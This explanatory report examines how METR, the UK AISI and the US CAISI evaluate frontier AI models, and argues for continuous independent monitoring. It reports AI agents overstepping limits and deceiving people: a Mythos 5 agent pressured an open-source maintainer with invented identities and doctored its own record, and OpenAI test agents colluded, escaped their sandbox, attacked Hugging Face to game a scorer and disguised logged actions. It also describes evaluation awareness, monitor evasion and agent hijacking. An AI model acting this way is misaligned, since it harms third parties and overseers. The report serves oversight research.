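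METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the project. This was partly why it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stood by its claims and conclusions.

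Any careful evaluator would leave out a claim it couldn't defend, but METR might have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and outsiders can't check this without the private reports. Avoiding comparisons has a more obvious drawback. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or regulator would want to know whose was the weakest, but they are unlikely to find out from a report designed to discourage comparisons.

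### How a true summary can mislead

METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated R&D shows how much a summary can leave out. The summary "METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D is very low" would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that METR found Anthropic's argument convincing.

METR (2026) thought that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own evaluations had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had credibly reported it doing so. The omission matters most for the next model, which will not have had months of public use when it launches. Without the full review, a reader would expect Anthropic's method to work for that model too.

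The staff survey behind Anthropic's argument lost information each time somebody condensed it. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and called Anthropic's statement inaccurate. The other 15 ended up choosing "unlikely", which on the form meant any probability below 50%, so an estimate of 40% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.

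Selective summaries can also make a result look worse than it is. In early 2026, a METR researcher testing Anthropic's monitoring systems disabled or fooled them with modest effort. That sounds alarming on its own, but METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because an AI agent does much of its planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read, METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

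Checking that every sentence is true would not have caught the problem in the summary about Opus 4.6 or the one about the monitors. The evaluator must be able to publish its reasons and reservations alongside its conclusion, or at least object publicly when a developer leaves them out.

### Redactions, corrections and vetoes

Developers have three good reasons to see a report before publication. It might expose a weakness that attackers could use, such as an unpatched flaw in a monitoring system. It might reveal trade secrets, such as the training details that Anthropic redacted. It might also contain mistakes. METR, for example, dropped several criticisms of the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic explained something METR had not known.

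A developer doesn't need a veto over the whole report for any of these reasons. It can protect secrets by removing specific passages, ideally marking each removal, and correct errors by commenting on a draft. The Frontier Risk Report shows that four large developers shared internal models and information without a right to approve the final text. But they could exit silently, so the pilot doesn't show that they would have joined without a way out.

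The best argument for giving developers broader rights over what is published is that they may share more if they feel safe. METR supported OpenAI's terms as a way to try out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. The argument made sense for early pilots, when METR was still working out what to ask. It is less convincing once a developer cites the evaluation as a reason to trust its models, because the public then needs to know that an unfavourable finding would also have been published.

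METR's published reports contain no case in which a developer made it change a conclusion. This is encouraging, but these are the reports that developers allowed to appear. METR's confidentiality rules are sensible precautions against leaks, though they also prevent outsiders from distinguishing a test that never took place from one whose results a developer suppressed. For example, METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because such denials let outsiders work out what METR does have.

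A developer can solve part of this problem by letting the evaluator announce its work, as Anthropic did for the 2026 reviews. The announcement reveals little when the model is already public. But before a model's release, the existence of a test may be a trade secret, so the evaluator might have to wait until then to say that it tested the model and whether the developer blocked its findings.

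## How does testing by government institutes differ?

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, much as METR does. But they answer to governments instead of donors or clients, and this affects what they know, whom they can warn and who can stop them from publishing.

### Mandates and agreements

AISI has £360 million of government money and roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that The Star republished. It focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

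CAISI's mandate has changed more. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and asked it to support American competitiveness and guard against foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. Its tasks include helping companies develop voluntary security standards, leading unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and checking foreign models for backdoors. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the institute did most of its testing as CAISI.

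Both institutes rely on developers' consent. The American institute, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that the British institute, AISI, gets recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

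### Classified expertise, public money and access to ministers

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult and which information is already public. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI works with the NCSC and with defence scientists. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told FedScoop in 2024 that much of the expertise needed to judge threats to national security was inside government.

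Public funding also means that AISI doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI to pay for its next test, and it can build a range such as Zero Energy without finding a customer for it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. AISI can't match the salaries that developers pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

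AISI can also warn ministers directly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI official at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Ministers can therefore learn about a dangerous capability long before AISI publishes its findings, or even if it never publishes them.

### No power to compel access or stop a release

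Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. AISI's researchers also get no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star, though developers have shared details of their safeguards. The British government has not ruled out a law on pre-deployment testing.

If AISI or CAISI finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer and other parts of government, but it can't block the release. Other US officials did intervene in 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little influence on a struggle among senior officials and business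 leaders.

The American government had the power to stop a model, but no rule tied its use to CAISI's test results. A developer could pass CAISI's tests and still lose access to foreign markets, or do badly on them and launch without restriction. AISI has no formal power either, but Transformer judged it more influential than CAISI because AISI feeds its findings into regulation and works with other British agencies.

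### Private feedback and the ChatGPT Agent case

AISI reports privately to developers, in selected public reports on individual models, and in trend reports that combine many models. Much of its work stays private. For example, when its testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, they could give OpenAI the successful prompts, which would have been dangerous to publish. OpenAI could then try to fix the problem and report back.

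The developer sometimes publishes these private findings later. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025.

CAISI found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

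From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around safeguards on many questions. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, and the reasoning of the models that monitored users. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

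OpenAI published its account on 12 September. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the findings, and NIST did the same for CAISI's work. The public therefore learned about the two government institutes' findings mainly from the companies they had tested.

OpenAI's account was more than advertising, because it disclosed a serious flaw and gave both a success rate and a repair time. It said much less about AISI's reports, describing several of the resulting fixes but not how serious each vulnerability was or how long each repair took. OpenAI also wrote that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, a judgement that AISI's own short post doesn't repeat. It makes sense to keep a vulnerability secret until the developer has fixed it, but OpenAI fixed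 the flaw it disclosed in one business day and published its account about two months after ChatGPT Agent's release.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview

The institutes have also published results themselves. In November 2024 they released their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was also the American institute's first evaluation. They tested the model's biology, cyber and software development skills, and compared it with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

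The upgraded Claude completed 90% of non-expert-level cyber tasks and 36% of those at the next level, apprentice. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them in some instances. Jailbreaks got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, which the institutes said was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety Institutes*, the comparisons were meant only to measure relative improvement. The test couldn't establish that the model was safe to release, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

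By April 2026 AISI was using much harder tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and published its results six days after the announcement.

AISI first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens each.

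The AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested whether the model could combine these skills in a full attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to those systems, so AISI couldn't tell how good it was at attacking them.

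Three successes in ten attempts show that the attack is possible but leave its success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence of progress.

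In this case, AISI quickly published results under its own name on a model that few outsiders could use. This contradicts the claim that outside results arrive late and through the developer.

### The unsanctioned actions of July 2026

AISI's fastest major disclosure after a test was about a failure of its own. In late July 2026, it compared a new cyber range with an existing one in a total of 122 runs using seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

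On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. When it reviewed them, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs for two of the models, and the rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

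| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

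The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also made mistakes, including a faulty prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

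AISI disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It named both developers and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also planned an independent review by METR. It's easier for an evaluator to publish quickly when the incident happened on its own systems, but AISI had to disclose its own errors to do so.

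### What pooled results can and can't show

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined results from two years of tests in fields such as cyber security, biology, chemistry and safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says ministers would use the report to inform policy and guide their work with developers.

Pooled results can show how fast the field is moving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. This rate matters more to a government planning its cyber defences than the score of any one model. Mythos Preview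 and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

A pooled result is much less useful to someone choosing a model. Suppose four models resist 95% of attacks and a fifth resists only 45%. Their average is 85%, which doesn't reveal that one is far weaker. AISI found that every leading model it had tested had major safety gaps. This shows that no developer had solved the problem, but a hospital or bank couldn't use it to find the safest product. Leaving out names can keep attackers from learning which system to target and may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it also protects the worst performer from criticism.

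Comparisons between models also depend on whether they were tested under the same conditions. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview and several other models up to 100 million tokens, but gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million. Because performance depends on the token budget, all of these models can be compared fairly only up to 10 million tokens. AISI's chart marks where the number of runs falls for several models, but a headline about the trend would probably omit this.

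Two trends can also differ because they measure different things. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put Chinese models roughly eight months behind the American frontier, according to NIST. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the gap between open and closed models in cyber skills only. The two figures don't contradict each other, and neither gives the gap for a particular pair of models.

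### What CAISI published in 2026

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Its best-known public reports cover Chinese models. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports of this order. He praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models and asked the administration to let it publish its research as far as possible.

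The order did not stop everything:

| Date (2026) | Output | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on tests in April | CAISI |
| 5 May | Announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI |
| July | Preliminary assessment, with AISI, of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model | CAISI, on NIST's website |
| October | DualChem, a test with 600 chemistry questions | The company Scale AI, CAISI's partner |
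| 16 October | Ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | CAISI and two other US agencies |

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quoted the assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, but he also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

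CAISI helped develop DualChem, a test published by Scale AI. Scale AI ran it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and models typically got about half of them right. Even when models recognised that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October are voluntary guidance and contain no test results. They advise developers to work with independent outside evaluators and to share incident details publicly as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

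A separate, classified system has taken over part of the testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA to develop secret benchmarks for cyber capabilities. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they give the model to their first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The full 30 days would give government testers at least 20 weekdays, far more than AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

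The public can't check the government's test results or the standard behind them. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* later reported that the framework was still unpublished. Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass or fail them, but it is harder to see why the whole framework must be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps to set the threshold and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes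 that federally funded research centres assess the work, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

### Independent of developers, dependent on governments

Government institutes can more plausibly claim to be financially independent of developers than Accenture can, but they also rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. AISI's record suggests it can criticise developers without losing that access. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra to test three months after AISI named the company in its incident report. As with METR, no public case shows what would happen if AISI called a model too dangerous to release.

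CAISI shows how a government can weaken its own evaluator. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements.

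In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (republished by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither outcome has been shown to have happened. The documented damage is to the centre's leadership and publications, which is serious because outsiders can't assess unpublished results.

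CAISI's small budget also weakens it. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

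Industrial policy can influence which models an institute tests and how officials present the results. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". A Republican congressman hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST (2025) reported that in December 2025 CAISI scored models on how often their answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

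The measurements could still be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it had set up DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly, a step that a biased evaluator might have skipped. But the US government had much more interest in publicising the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones. Even if every number in CAISI's public reports was correct, a reader who relied on them could easily get a distorted picture of where the risks are.

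AISI belongs to a government department too, and ministers could cut its budget or change its priorities. The British government wants AISI's reports to give the public "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI, so it has a reason to highlight successes. So far AISI has kept publishing unflattering results about American models, while CAISI has largely stopped publishing its own assessments of them. This makes a British institute one of the main public sources of government test results on American AI, although it depends on American companies for access and has no authority over them.

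## What does a one-off test miss that continuous monitoring could catch?

AISI spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6 and four testing GPT-6.2 Astra, both shortly before release. A test like this covers one late checkpoint in one setup. It can miss harm the model does earlier, changes the developer makes later, and mistakes by the developer's staff. It can also give a false result if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

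### Before, after and around the test

A model can cause harm while the developer is still training it, because AI agents practise on real computers with real software tools. Developers also run their own risky tests long before outside evaluators get access. Those evaluators may never see a model that the developer uses internally but doesn't plan to release.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) also argues that a dangerous tendency may be easier to see partway through training than at the end. A developer that notices alarming reasoning in a model may respond by adding training examples with nicer reasoning. After many corrections like this, the final checkpoint could look harmless even if the model's aims haven't changed. Apollo Research is very uncertain how likely this is. It also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in persuading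 developers that they need the service.

Changes after release can make an accurate result out of date. AISI suggests testing again when the developer significantly updates a model, gives it new tools such as web search, lets it take in longer texts or fine-tunes it for a particular field. New agent software from other companies may also bring out abilities that nobody could elicit before.

The software and instructions around a model can greatly change its behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI compared how often a model attacked systems outside its task in a bare research setup and in the setup used by Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The rate in the Codex setup could be less than 1% of the rate in the research setup, so an evaluator who tested only the product would learn very little about the risk inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become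 misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Testing a model also doesn't show whether the developer's staff read their alerts, who can stop an experiment, or whether a warning reaches anyone with authority. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved failures in all three areas.

### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests of a training method meant to reduce scheming. The method worked fairly well, but Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. Evaluation awareness rose from about 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives the same 20.6% but compares it with 1% to 2% for a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the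 size of the increase is less certain than the 20.6% figure.

Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20.6% of the test runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 8%, fairly close to the 10% expected in ordinary use. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate will be only 2.8%.

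Newer figures are hard to compare. In May 2026 Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, but its published findings give no percentage. Counting how often a model mentions a test can also understate how often it recognizes one. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested, but it could usually recognize a test when asked.

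Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with models that may behave well because they recognize a test. Monitoring a model's ordinary work inside the company could also help, because real tasks contain fewer signs of a test. But a model may learn that the company monitors this work, and then it could behave well there too.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

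In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent should have worked alone and without internet access. Instead, the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline:

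| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages on the shared service | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator rights on the service | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
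| 4–6 July | The agents' activity made the service fail | Staff took it offline and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | None relevant | After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to identify its agents as the likely attackers |

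OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack nine days after it began and four days after the victim disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The responders on 27 June found the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still had not understood its significance in early July.

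### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined largely because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat.

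Impossible tasks seem to have started the cheating. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not remove the main reason for another attack.

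OpenAI and METR also reported different findings about whether agents had tampered with records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had disguised some of their recorded actions. All were small tests of the technique. OpenAI and METR may have meant different logs, but anyone who relies on transcripts to monitor agents needs to know which records the agents can alter.

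OpenAI omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents from its report, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR didn't print the prompt either, but it supplied some of the missing information by confirming that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method.

### What the investigators could examine

The investigators could read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they query the main model, which OpenAI had cut off access to after the attack.

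The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR estimated that the final set contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the additional transcripts, but the investigators needed two further invitations to get them.

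OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with METR. This scope excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

OpenAI reported that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training sometimes rewarded this. No outsider has publicly confirmed that account. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's findings neither support nor contradict that number.

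METR had said in July that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days were enough to reconstruct most of what the agents did, but not to explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

### Could a test of the finished model have caught this?

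Apollo Research has argued that testing a final checkpoint before release could not have caught the attack. The usual pre-release testing would clearly have missed the main model, because it was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents had also been exchanging forbidden messages since May, during training.

The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, is less clear. METR's June evaluation, an ordinary outside test, had found before the attack that the model cheated unusually often, and this habit was behind the attack. But METR's tasks weren't designed to show what hundreds of such agents would do once they found each other.

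Apollo's test of Sol gave less warning. In a summary dated 9 July, Apollo reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The attack doesn't disprove this, because Apollo was comparing models, Sol accounted for only a small share of the attackers, and the agents were trying to pass a test, which is different from pursuing a hidden long-term goal. But a reader of the summary would hardly have expected Sol agents to attack another company two days later.

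An evaluator might have caught more by testing the research model before OpenAI used it internally. The test would have needed impossible tasks, a large budget and several agents on a shared system. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, so a short test with a small budget could easily have missed the problem. Apollo's claim holds for outside testing as companies practised it in July 2026, but it is too strong if it means that no test of a finished checkpoint could have revealed the danger.

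### What to watch, and how quickly to respond

Monitoring would have had to cover the agents' reasoning and actions during both training and testing. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but it had focused more on internal coding work than on research experiments. The monitors would also have had to track many agents together, because a single message on a shared service can seem harmless.

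The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which made detection fairly easy. Even spot checks would probably have found some of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4%, and a random sample of 100 would have included at least one of them about 98% of the time. The reviewer would still have had to spot the relevant passage, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

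Stopping the July attack required speed. The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. The first successful intrusion at Hugging Face came early on 11 July, a little over two days after that message. An outside reviewer who visited once a week could easily have come too late to stop it.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. Staff paged for a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but METR did not check it. OpenAI also expanded the system after it knew about the attack, and detecting the same attack again is easier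 than detecting a new one. METR and Redwood's separate review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions.

Outsiders can't realistically provide the 30-minute response. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it. Outsiders could have been more useful in the weeks before the attack. An internal team saw warning signs around 26 May, about 46 days before the attack, and staff let the test continue on 27 June, 14 days before it. An evaluator with access to the record of alerts could have asked why the test was still running, though OpenAI might not have listened.

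### Four tests of continuous independent monitoring

Continuous independent monitoring is standing outside scrutiny of a developer's training, internal use and releases, without a link to any one launch. An arrangement has to pass four tests to deserve the name. METR's investigation was never meant to be continuous, but it shows what each test demands:

| Test | What it requires | METR's investigation |
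|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Outsiders can examine training and internal use, including models that the company won't release | Mostly one week of internal testing, no training |
| Standing access | Outsiders can look at any time without a new invitation | Three visits, each by invitation |
| Freedom to choose | Outsiders decide which questions, periods and systems to examine | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI, though METR could request more data |
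| Freedom to report | Outsiders can publish their conclusions and explain what they couldn't examine | METR could describe its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

A developer's own monitoring can pass the first two tests, but it isn't independent. OpenAI's November 2026 embedded pilots extend outside scrutiny to training, but Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

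Freedom to choose what to examine may be the hardest of the four to secure. A company can share a lot of data and still direct attention away from a problem, perhaps unintentionally. OpenAI started the investigation period on 26 June because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day. The reason is sensible, but that start date excluded the first seven weeks of warnings.

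Outsiders don't need to monitor everything all the time. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated checks would cover things that can change from day to day, such as a model's settings.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Continuous access doesn't by itself make a conclusion reliable, because an evaluator could receive daily reports from the developer and have no way to check them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels instead describe what an evaluator can use.

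| Level | What the audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
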